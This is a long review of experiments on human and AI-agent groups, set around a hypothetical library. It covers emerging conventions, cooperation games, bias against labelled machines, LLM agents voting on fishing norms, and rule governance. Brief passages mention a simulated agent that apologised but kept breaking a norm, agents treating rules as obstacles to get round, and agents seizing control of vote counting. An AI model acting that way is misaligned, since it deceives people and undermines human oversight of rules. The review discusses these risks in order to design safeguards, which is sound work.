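They interpret these results as three regimes, in which a few agents help people agree, a moderate share disrupts agreement, and a large majority restores it around the agents' style of description. The group with three agents ended up using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 (purely geometric) to 1 (a vivid real-world likeness), the final descriptions averaged 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with 18.

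The players were forming a convention rather than a norm, because they gained by matching one another but had no way to object to a description. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model from early 2025 that is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### Measuring who influenced whom

Chen and colleagues first compared how far the people and the agents had each moved towards the other's opening descriptions. With three agents in the group, the agents seemed to move further than the people, though three agents are too few to be sure. In the groups with more agents, the people moved further.

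They then traced where the final vocabulary came from. For each word that players used in every one of the last five rounds, a program counted how often agents and humans had used it in the three rounds from its first appearance, and adjusted for the size of each side:

s = (u_A / p_A) / (u_A / p_A + u_H / p_H)

Here u_A and u_H are the numbers of early uses by agents and humans, and p_A and p_H are their shares of the group. Suppose a group has eight agents and sixteen people, and the agents together account for nine early uses of a word and the people together for another nine. The adjusted counts are 27 for the agents and 13.5 for the people, so s is 0.67. A score of 0.5 means that neither side used the word more than its size would predict.

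According to the paper, agents contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words when they made up a third of the group. This overstates their role because the formula already adjusts for group size, so the figure should be compared with 50 per cent rather than 33. For a single word, a score of 0.607 means that agents made about 44 per cent of the early uses.

A program measured influence on ideas by clustering descriptions that mentioned similar objects, properties and relations, then applying the same formula to each cluster. When agents made up a third of the players, their influence on ideas was about 0.36, so people still had more influence. In the group with 18 agents, it reached 1. None of the six people in that group had used any surviving idea in the three rounds starting with that idea's first appearance, so the agents' concepts had completely displaced the human ones.

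Chen and colleagues also divided influence on ideas by influence on words. They used this ratio to compare three further groups, each with eight agents, with the original one:

| Agents | Agreement | Ideas-to-words ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| More accommodating: told to reuse their partner's phrasing | No significant change | 0.342 |
| More stubborn: told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.304 |
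| Weaker model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 0.725 | 0.462 |

Stubborn agents reduced agreement but increased the ratio. The ratio can rise either because agents' ideas gained influence or because their words lost it, so by itself it is a poor measure of dominance. Chen and colleagues explain the weaker model's result by saying that it could not keep its wording consistent, which left the people free to converge among themselves. If they are right, a library that upgraded its agents could unintentionally change how its readers talk.

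After the game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. On a five-point scale, they were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. However, they were guessing from the text, so they may have disliked geometric descriptions rather than machines. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, but that group included only six people.

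### One group is one observation

The five conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people, exactly enough to fill the human seats in one group per condition. The three further conditions had 16 people each, also in a single group. Chen and colleagues report very small p-values, but they calculated these as if the members of a group were independent, even though members influence one another for 40 rounds. If "rabbit" happens to catch on early, all 24 members may end up using it, while another group with the same composition might stay split between "rabbit" and "dancer".

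The results therefore show that these groups differed, but not that the share of agents caused the difference. Even if the share had no effect, the two middle groups would be the lowest of the five by chance one time in ten. The evidence for disruption is slightly better when agents make up a third of the group, because the accommodating and stubborn agents did not restore agreement either. But all these groups are compared with a single human-only group, and five points are too few to locate the boundaries between regimes.

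Averaging over all pairs can also produce a dip and a recovery by arithmetic. Suppose that people agree well with people and agents with agents, but people and agents agree poorly with each other. The average then falls as the number of mixed pairs rises:

| Agents | Human pairs | Agent pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 276 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 210 | 3 | 63 |
| 8 | 120 | 28 | 128 |
| 12 | 66 | 66 | 144 |
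| 18 | 15 | 153 | 108 |

If similarity is 0.8 for pairs of the same kind and 0.4 for mixed pairs (both numbers are invented), the average falls from 0.80 with no agents to 0.59 with 12, then recovers to 0.64 with 18, without anyone changing their behaviour. Part of the recovery that Chen and colleagues found may therefore come from copies of one model agreeing with one another, which they already did more than people did before the first round. This would not explain the rise with three agents. A tester should report agreement separately for pairs of people, pairs of agents and mixed pairs.

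In a second experiment, described in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed people, agents or an equal mixture of both on a grid of 25 positions. Each participant read the neighbours' statements on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, chose one and rewrote it. After eight rounds, polarisation was 0.45 in the human group and 0.20 in the mixed one. Gaubert and colleagues ran each group only once, so the difference could be misleading, and they call the results preliminary.

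They ran the agent-only version 21 times, however, and its final polarisation averaged 0.36. The effect size they report for two versions of the instructions implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.29, which is larger than the gap of 0.25 between the human group and the mixed group. Human groups may vary less than agent groups, but one run isn't enough to tell.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 20 players choose between two identical roads for 40 rounds, and repeated each mixture of people and AI agents eight times. A road used by n players took 20 + 4n minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Before each choice, a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round and warned that many drivers might now switch to it. In six all-human groups given this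 message, people stayed near an even split. Nearly all the agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 mini, heeded the warning and avoided the road it named.

| Agents among 20 players | Average for everyone | Average for people | Average for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 | 80.2 |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With ten agents in the group, the agents' journeys took nine minutes longer than people's, but a tester who looked only at the overall average would see almost no harm. If each agent were travelling for a client, the clients would suffer the delay.

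Ezaki and colleagues compared groups rather than individual players. They organised the 24 groups into eight blocks, each with one group of every mixture. In all eight blocks, the split was more uneven in groups with more agents. If the mixture made no difference and the blocks were independent, the chance of this pattern appearing in every block would be 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. But they recruited people for some blocks in the same period. Counting those blocks together leaves four independent comparisons, which raises the chance to 1 in 16, and a stricter grouping leaves two, which raises it to 1 in 4. The groups that needed the most people also filled first, so some of the difference could be due to the kind of person who signs up early. Even so, eight groups per mixture provide much better evidence about the effect of agent share than one group per condition can.

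### A shared pot with one machine

In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used this game to test whether people follow a norm of contributing when one group member is a machine.

Each group had three people and one programmed player. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A contributed token returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, but if everyone gave everything, each player ended the round with 150. Half of the groups were told that the fourth player was human and half that it was an AI. The programmed player always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from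 the previous round. People saw the total after each round, but not who had given what.

Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, with almost no difference between the labels. People gave more if they or the others had given more in the previous round.

Mutzner and colleagues also asked what people considered appropriate. On a four-point scale, participants rated giving nothing at 1.3, giving 50 tokens at 3.2, and giving 75 or 100 at about 3.45. They also estimated how much the others had given and how much others thought they should give. The answers were nearly the same under both labels. Among the survey questions about the group, the one exception was that people grouped with a supposed AI were slightly less likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour to the group's expectations.

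Each participant then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of the same group, as a test of whether the norm lasted. People who had contributed more were more likely to cooperate, and the label again made no detectable difference.

### What an absence of difference can establish

A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one does not show that two conditions are the same. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter. They then check whether the range of plausible values for the difference, usually a 90 per cent confidence interval, lies entirely within that limit in either direction.

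Mutzner and colleagues set the limit at 5 tokens. They estimated that people gave 0.4 tokens less with a supposed AI, with an interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more, so the result passed. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect of the label in this game. But several details weaken the claim of equivalence:

- They had not registered the limit before the experiment.
- Their main model treats the 236 participants as separate even though they played in about 80 groups, which probably makes the interval too narrow.
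- The model compares people who gave the same amount in the previous round, so it leaves out differences that build up over time. A steady difference of 3.75 tokens would grow to about 3.75 / (1 − 0.28) = 5.2, because people carry over roughly 28 per cent of a change in their own giving to the next round.

The machine's behaviour made no detectable difference either. A player that always gives everything adds 100 tokens a round more than one that gives nothing. The model holds the others' previous contributions constant, which hides part of any response to that difference, but the raw averages also largely overlapped. If people barely reacted to a difference of 100 tokens, it is not surprising that they ignored a label. Mutzner and colleagues accept that people might respond differently if they could see what the machine gave.

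### Labels that people can act on

People did respond to labels in a three-player bargaining game. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a study of 2,234 people in 776 groups. In each of ten rounds, the players had to divide 12 points, and any two of them could make a deal that left out the third. All the players were human, but in mixed groups one or two of them were labelled as AI on their opponents' screens. Players did not know their own label.

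Players labelled AI earned £0.73 a round and the others £0.88, a gap of about 18 per cent. They took part in slightly fewer deals (83.5 per cent against 88.2 per cent), but most of the gap came from getting worse terms when they were included. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The gap showed little sign of closing over the ten rounds.

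The results may differ because people in the bargaining game could see whom they were dealing with and treat that player differently, while people in the public goods game saw only a total. However, hiding individual contributions is not enough to remove the effect of a label. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar public goods game in which every player was human. When people saw only the total, they still gave less if they believed that all three partners were machines, but not if they believed that only one or two were.

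A human majority may therefore have mattered more than the hidden contributions. A human majority did not protect players in the bargaining game, where the gap was largest when a single supposed AI faced two players labelled human. The two games differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to identify the cause. An experiment could identify it by running the public goods game with one labelled AI and showing individual contributions to half of the groups.

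### Whether people sanction machines as they do people

In other versions of their game, Makovi and colleagues let players pay to reward or punish one another after each round. The table gives the share of opportunities that players used:

| | Partners labelled human | Partners labelled machines |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, when only rewards were available | 73% | 47% |
| Rewards, when both were available | 46% | 31% |
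| Punishments, when only punishments were available | 2% | about 4% |
| Punishments, when both were available | 3% | about 4% |

People rewarded supposed machines much less and hardly punished anyone. Groups with supposed machines also contributed less in most versions, which left less to reward, so the lower reward rate is not clear evidence of bias.

Rewards or punishments alone raised contributions, but the gap between partners labelled human and partners labelled machine closed only when rewards and punishments were both available. Makovi and colleagues suggest that people with supposed machine partners often tried giving less once they had earned rewards, and that the possibility of punishment stopped them. They found this pattern after looking at the data, so it needs a new test.

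Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, held the partner's behaviour constant. They told participants that a person or a bot had given a token to somebody, or had kept it, and asked whether they wanted to give that player a token of their own. Withholding a token served as the punishment. The table shows how many gave one:

| The player had | If the player was a person | If the player was a bot |
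|---|---|---|
| Given to a person | 68% | 43% |
| Given to a bot | 63% | 43% |
| Refused a person | 16% | 12% |
| Refused a bot | 22% | 11% |

People rewarded a bot less than a person for the same generous act. They also forgave a person more readily for refusing a bot than for refusing another person. In the library, onlookers may therefore object less when a reader blocks the shelving robot than when a reader blocks a librarian. If the robot needs a clear path, staff should not rely on readers to stop each other from blocking it.

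In a second experiment, Harrell and Traeger placed two people and two bots in a circle in which each player gave tokens to the next. The bots copied the generosity of the player they were giving to. People who knew which players were bots gave about half a token less, out of ten, than people who thought everyone was human. The reduction came from people who were giving to a bot and thought it less deserving of help. Their lower giving then spread around the circle because the other players responded to it.

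An earlier experiment suggests a remedy. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023), a person or a bot could play each of three roles: someone who needed help, someone who could give it, and someone who could punish a refusal. Harrell and Traeger report that people were less willing to punish somebody who had refused to help a bot, and that helping or punishing earned less trust when bots were involved. Telling people how widely others shared the norm of helping could reduce the difference in trust. A notice saying that most readers think people should keep the robot's path clear might do the same, if a survey has shown that most readers do think so.

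### Planning a trial in the library

The library should test with the share of agents it expects and with a larger share. One shelving robot among 50 readers is unlikely to displace their vocabulary. But booking agents could soon outnumber the people who book for themselves, and the road experiment suggests that problems may appear only after agents become common. Agents from a single supplier are also likely to react alike, so the library could include a version of the test in which their choices vary. In a 2017 experiment that Ezaki and colleagues cite, bots that acted slightly at random improved coordination among people.

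People who are told that machines are present may still not know which members are machines. In the road experiment, people knew that some players were agents, but on average they guessed that agents made up 63 per cent of players when the true share was 25 per cent, and 69 per cent when it was 75 per cent. A tester should therefore ask participants what they believed as well as record what they were told. Participants may also doubt false labels. In the public goods experiment, 44 of the 236 people doubted what they had been told about their group. A library should not try to mislead its own readers, and could not do so for long.

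It may also matter who benefits from the machine's success. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that people reciprocated more when they knew that a human received the machine's earnings. In the bargaining game, describing the AI as acting for a person made little difference, but that result narrowly failed an equivalence test, so a modest benefit remains possible. The library could test this by having the booking agent state which student it represents in half of the trial and checking whether others are then more willing to swap rooms with it.

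The agent's behaviour is easier to change than people's attitudes. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes agents that were identified as machines and exchanged messages with people before each round of a game. People cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but less with selfish agents or those that always cooperated. An agent that gives up its room whenever anyone asks might get less cooperation than one that expects something in return. The tester also has to keep the exact model and its settings constant. In the road experiment, letting the agents reason before choosing cut the average journey in all-agent groups from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. Agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even without the warning.

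Researchers should measure what people do, what they think others expect, and who bears the burdens, and keep measuring after the machine is removed. In 2023, Shirado and colleagues had pairs of people steer robotic vehicles remotely with help from an automatic system. Yasseri and colleagues note that tracking the participants' concessions after the help ended revealed effects on reciprocity that measuring only immediate performance would have missed. The library could switch off the booking agent for a week and count how often students still offer one another unused rooms.

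The number of groups usually limits what a trial can establish. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each condition is:

n = 16 × (standard deviation between groups / difference to detect)²

With the figures from the opinion experiment, this gives 16 × (0.29 / 0.25)² ≈ 22 groups per condition. Each human-only group in that experiment had 200 people, so the human-only condition alone would need about 4,400. Small groups need fewer people each, which is how the bargaining experiment could run 776, but they cannot show how a convention spreads among dozens of people.

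A library has only one community of readers, so it would have to compare periods of time. Staff could divide 12 weeks into pairs of neighbouring weeks and toss a coin to decide which week in each pair has the new agent. Even with 3,000 bookings, the trial would have only six comparisons. If the agent had no effect, the chance of it appearing to improve matters in all six would be 1 in 64. One bad week, or a habit carried over from one week to the next, could spoil a comparison. Staff should therefore exclude exam week and leave a few days between the two weeks of each pair.

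## Making and changing the rules from within

A trial may show that the three-hour limit on study rooms leaves some empty at lunchtime while students queue for others. The library committee could change the limit, but it meets only once a month. Library users and booking agents notice the problem the same day and may already be working around it. A designer can give them a procedure for changing the rule, but should also expect them to develop new rules without one.

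### Ostrom's principles as a program

Elinor Ostrom, a political economist, studied communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that managed a shared resource without privatising it or handing it to a central authority. Some of their institutions lasted and others did not. In 1990 she set out eight principles for institutions that last, which *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* summarises. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of the eight into formal rules and tested them in a simulation.

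| Ostrom's principle | In the simulation |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only members may draw on the resource, and a gatekeeper can exclude them |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The method of sharing can change with the level of the resource |
| Those affected help to change the rules | Members vote on the method |
| Users, or people accountable to them, do the monitoring | The monitor has to be a member |
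| Graduated sanctions | Suspension for 5, 10 and then 15 steps, followed by exclusion |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Members can appeal against a sanction |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | There is no outside authority |
| Layers of institutions within larger ones | Left to later work |

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use, such as who gets a room. Collective-choice rules govern how members choose the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may write the collective-choice rules. Higher-level rules are harder to change, so members can argue about room limits without also arguing about how to count votes.

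Pitt and colleagues write the rules in the Event Calculus, a logic in which events start and end the periods during which something is true. The rule for voting, slightly simplified, is:

pow(A, vote(A, X, M, I)) at T ← status(M, I) = open at T ∧ role_of(A, member, I) at T ∧ A has not yet voted on M

An agent has the power to vote on a motion if the ballot is open, the agent is a member of the institution and it has not already voted. A vote sent without this power has no effect. An agent in the role of head closes the ballot and has a duty to declare the result that the votes support. If the motion was how to share the resource and most members chose rationing, rationing takes effect when the head declares the result.

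The head's duty to report the vote truthfully is a separate rule from the head's power to change a rule by reporting the result. If the power covers any result the head reports, a false report still changes the rule, so a designer should limit the power to the true result. The head also imposes sanctions and decides appeals against them, which few libraries would accept.

The appeal rule also has a fault. A successful appeal lowers a member's sanction level by one, but members can request resources only at level zero. A member cleared of a second offence would therefore drop from level two to level one and remain suspended until the head reset the level.

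### How long the resource lasted

Pitt and colleagues simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool whose refill rate changed every 50 steps. At each step, members voted between two allocation methods, a queue that gives agents what they ask for and a ration that divides what is left. The researchers ran each set of principles 100 times, for up to 500 steps. In the table, total use is the amount all the agents took over a run, in thousands of units, and its theoretical maximum is about 2,002.

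| Principles in force | What happened | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| *All members obey, half the outsiders steal* | | |
| Boundaries | Every pool ran out at around step 140 | 597 |
| Boundaries and allocation | A fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| The same, with voting | No pool ran out | 1,993 |
| *Half the members also take too much, and some make mistakes* | | |
| Boundaries, allocation and voting | Four-fifths ran out before step 140, the rest not long after step 300 | 765 |
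| The same, with monitoring | Very few ran out, but far more than 50 members were gone | 1,000 |
| The same, with graduated sanctions | No pool ran out | 1,537 |
| The same, with appeals | Very few ran out, and more members stayed | 1,581 |

Monitoring without graduated sanctions saved the resource by expelling members for a first offence, including those who had made an honest mistake. The milder, graduated sanctions gave offenders a chance to reform.

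Pitt and colleagues conclude that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution, but their own results show that adding a principle can do harm. When all members obeyed, frequent monitoring emptied every pool before step 150. Each check used 50 units, so ten checks a step used 500, about an eighth of what the pool could supply. With a tenth as many checks, very few pools ran out. When half the members took too much, the benefit of frequent checks outweighed the resources they used.

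The large gain from voting is also weaker evidence for self-government than it seems. In the runs without voting, an outside authority chose the method by the same process as the members, but only once every 50 steps, while the members chose at every step. The comparison therefore shows that the method has to change quickly when the resource does, and an outside authority that reacted as quickly might have done as well. For the library, this supports letting someone adjust the room limit at lunchtime, but it does not show that the readers have to be the ones who adjust it.

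### Agents that write their own rules

The members in that simulation could only choose from a list. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let LLM agents propose rules in their own words. The agents fish in a shared lake. Each chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and its catch is:

h = α × e × R

R is the amount of fish in the lake and α is how efficient fishing is. The fish regrow fastest when the lake holds half the fish it can support. Under the regrowth formula, the lake can supply at most 5 per cent of its capacity each round at a growth rate of 0.2, and 15 per cent at a rate of 0.6.

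Earlier, similar experiments usually told agents the exact payoffs of their actions, so a model could repeat a strategy from its training data. In this experiment, the agents received no payoff formula. They saw the state of the lake, their own results and those of a few others, and could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a norm in one sentence and then voted on the proposals. The program sent the winning sentence to everyone.

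The design crossed slow-growing and fast-growing lakes with altruistic and selfish starting values. Altruistic agents began with a maxim such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish agents began with one about maximising their catch. Some groups mixed the two. Seven models played ten runs in each condition, for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the lake collapsed or any agent starved.

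| Model | Slow-growing lake | Fast-growing lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer with altruistic values | Often reached round 50, and lasted significantly longer than every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | Lasted longer with altruistic values | Levelled off at about 30 rounds, whatever the values |
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 32B | Tended to collapse early, whatever the values | Often lasted longer with selfish values; some altruistic groups starved |

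DeepSeek-R1 did well in the lake where the fish stock grew quickly because it settled on a level of fishing and later raised it cautiously, while GPT-4o's proposals hardly changed. The differences in the lake where the stock grew slowly are less certain, since only Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o differed significantly from each other there.

In the fast-growing lake, the choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival and the starting values for 2 per cent. Carefully instructing a library's booking agents to be considerate may therefore affect the rules they adopt less than the supplier's decision to replace the model. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the differences between them are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but replacing a model may still matter more than the instructions it is given.

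Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the models with parts of the design removed. Groups that could neither vote nor see how others were doing lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Letting them see others' results raised this only to 17.6, while letting them vote instead raised it to 27.1. Groups that could do both lasted about 23 rounds, judging by the reported averages. Agents that can see who is doing best may copy whoever is overfishing most successfully, and this seems to have reduced the gain from voting. The exception was GPT-4o, which lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone, about half as long as the other two models.

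### Norms that spread without a vote

Most unwritten library norms never went to a ballot. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, built an early architecture, CRSEC, for LLM agents that pick up norms from one another in conversation. Ten agents spent two simulated days around a café. Three were "norm entrepreneurs", who started with norms of their own and tried to persuade others to adopt them. A norm spreads in these steps:

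1. An agent sees somebody break one of its norms and decides whether to speak up.
2. The listener extracts a possible norm from the conversation and rates its importance from 1 to 100.
3. The listener checks that the norm matches what was said, has the right type, and neither repeats nor contradicts a norm it already holds.
4. If the norm passes, the listener takes it into account in its plans and actions, and may correct others.

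In all five runs, every agent came to accept and follow the norms against smoking indoors and being noisy in public. One agent, a habitual smoker called Carlos, apologised when another asked him to put out his cigarette, but lit up again twelve minutes later. He adopted the norm after a second reminder, and the next day he corrected somebody else. Tipping took longer to catch on but did so in every run, although half the agents had opposed it at first. Some norms also appeared that nobody had supplied, such as keeping the environment healthy.

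These results show that the steps work together, but the set-up favoured this outcome. All three entrepreneurs opposed indoor smoking, and two of the three supported tipping. Agents who liked to smoke had that preference in their description but no stored norm supporting it. The third step also makes norms hard to change, because an agent rejects any new norm that contradicts one it holds. If library agents built this way learned a two-hour limit, they would reject a three-hour limit proposed later until somebody deleted the old norm.

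Agents can also converge without discussion. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had LLM agents play the naming game, a standard test of how conventions form. As Anagnou and Salge describe it, a program repeatedly pairs two of 24 agents at random, and each picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds and does not know that it belongs to a larger group. The groups nevertheless settled on a shared name.

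The groups also favoured some names over others, even when individual agents started with no preference. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* notes that a group can agree on a word that its members were unlikely to choose alone. Such a bias could arise if, for example, agents tried A and B equally often at first but abandoned B more readily after a mismatch. Each failed round would then shift the group towards A, and testing agents individually before they interacted would not reveal why.

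A convention can also change from within, as when small groups of agents that always used a different name overturned an established one. In theoretical models, the share needed is between 10 and 40 per cent of the population, while real-world estimates range from 0.3 per cent for some changes in language to 30–40 per cent for gender conventions in company leadership. Designers therefore cannot assume that a convention is safe whenever dissenters are below a fixed percentage.

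Critics objected that convergence was trivial because the rules of the game lead agents to reuse words that have worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that those rules are standard for the game, and that the critics overlook collective bias and the effect of minorities. The reply is convincing on those two findings. But they concede that the experiment was not meant to show that conventions arise under arbitrary conditions, so the convergence itself is little evidence of how agents would behave with no reward for matching.

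### When agreement is a norm

Researchers usually test for a norm by counting how many agents behave alike. Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*, also require members to expect one another to comply, which a count cannot show. Anagnou and Salge reject the usual definition for language models because the mechanism behind the models' agreement may be unknown.

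In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, a language model read that several other participants had all given the same wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly alone, and it often switched to their answer. The other participants were only lines of text and could not react to the model, so it conformed without belonging to any group. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity, a habit that human communities once maintained and that the model copied from their writing.

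They propose three tests that involve changing the system and seeing what happens. Suppose the library's booking agents have all begun to leave ten minutes free between bookings.

| Test | In the library | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour become more alike over time? | Compare the gaps the agents left in the first and fourth weeks | There is no regularity to explain |
| Does it depend on how members treat one another? | Stop agents from refusing swaps with those that leave no gap, and see whether the gaps disappear | The habit may come from training or the booking software, unless members enforced it earlier |
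| Do similar groups settle on different behaviour? | Start several copies of the system and see whether some settle on five minutes or none | The structure of the situation, or a shared bias, forces one outcome |

The exception in the second row matters because people, and perhaps some agents, keep following a norm after enforcement stops. The tester needs records from earlier weeks to rule this out. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of a deployed system with the members' influence on one another removed, so that the library would not have to experiment on its readers. They also warn testers to measure actions rather than words, since an LLM agent may apologise and promise to change without changing, as Carlos did after the first complaint.

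The experiments on emergence pass some of these tests. Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment partway through runs with simple rule-based agents, and cooperation collapsed faster, as the second test requires. They do not report doing the same with the language models. In the café, tipping won all five runs, with no sign of a second possible outcome. Five runs are too few to rule one out, though, because even if tipping had only a two-in-three chance of winning each run, it would win all five about 13 per cent of the time.

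The naming game passes all three tests, though Anagnou and Salge consider the third a weak pass because of the collective bias. Even that weak pass can depend on group size. They report a 2026 study in which Flint and colleagues extracted choice probabilities from four models and used them to simulate larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. A pilot with 24 booking agents could therefore settle on a different practice each time it was run, even if the full system would always settle on the same one.

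A practice can pass all three tests and still be a convention rather than a norm. In the naming game, two agents that pick different names each lose 50 points, but the program deducts the points, and neither agent has demanded anything of the other. To find out whether agents demand the ten-minute gap, a tester could let them report a booking that leaves no gap, in a case where the booking does not affect their own and reporting it puts them at a small disadvantage. If they still report it, and reports make others leave a gap, the practice is a norm in the full sense. If they leave gaps only because back-to-back bookings fail, it is a convention and will probably disappear when the software improves.

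### Who may amend the rules

LLM agents can propose rules, vote on them and drift into new practices much faster than a committee can. Pitt and colleagues see this speed as a reason to let them do this, because decisions in the networks they consider, such as power grids and cloud computing, are too fast, frequent and complicated for an operator to step in. Ostrom's third principle also supports letting those who live under a rule help decide it, because they know local conditions. Agents have this kind of practical knowledge. For example, a booking agent that handles hundreds of requests a day will notice the empty rooms at lunchtime before any librarian does.

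Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, proposes an architecture in which human values take precedence over anything the agents decide. It is intended for open networks such as the one around OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents. The social network associated with OpenClaw had more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12 per cent of them active. The architecture follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every society has to secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four, giving sixteen institutions.

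Three of the sixteen bodies deal directly with changing rules. A constitutional body sets out what agents may do, the limits of their authority and the procedure for amendments. A second body, above it, preserves the basic human values that any amendment must serve and watches for drift away from them. A third submits norms that arise among the agents to people for review. Ruan compares the arrangement to a thermostat, which uses little energy but controls a furnace that uses a great deal.

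Ruan compared OpenClaw's surroundings with this plan and found at most 19 per cent of the 64 functions on the checklist. The institutions for preserving values were among the weakest. The comparison measures how far the network differs from the plan and doesn't test whether the plan would work. Ruan accepts that the recommendation to have all sixteen institutions is based on theory, and that agents may treat the rules as obstacles to get round.

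The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Pitt and colleagues let agents vote on operational and collective-choice rules, but they define no constitutional rules and keep the head's role and the basic method of counting votes fixed. Ruan allows several ways of setting collective goals, including votes and forums, within limits set by people. They do disagree over Ostrom's seventh principle, that outside authorities should not challenge a community's right to make its own institutions. The principle protects people in a fishing village from a distant government, but in a network of agents it would protect software from the people it serves, so a designer has good reason to drop it.

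The library could use Ostrom's levels to divide rule-making between agents and people. Agents might adjust the room limit within a range of two to four hours, with the old limit returning after a week unless a librarian renews the change. The fixed range stops a series of small changes from adding up to a policy that nobody approved. Readers and staff would vote on the range itself and on who may vote. In the notation of Pitt and colleagues, this means adding a condition to the voting rule that the voter must be a person. The condition must also cover motions about how to count votes, or agents could gain control of the higher level by changing the count.

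Even if only students have votes, one supplier's model could decide the outcome when many students let agents vote for them. Suppose 400 students can vote, 300 of them leave it to their booking agents, and 240 of those agents run on the same supplier's model. An update to that model could shift 60 per cent of the votes without any student changing their mind. The library can prevent this by counting an agent's vote only once its student has confirmed it. Turnout would fall, but the remaining votes would reflect what students want.

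Voting rules don't control the practices that agents adopt without a formal decision. If a committed minority can overturn a convention in the naming game, a few dozen agents that always refuse to swap rooms might end the custom of swapping while the written rules stay the same. Staff would find no amendment in the log of rule changes, so they would have to look at what members are doing. They would then have to ask readers whether they want the custom back and, if they do, restore it by adding a written rule or changing the agents.
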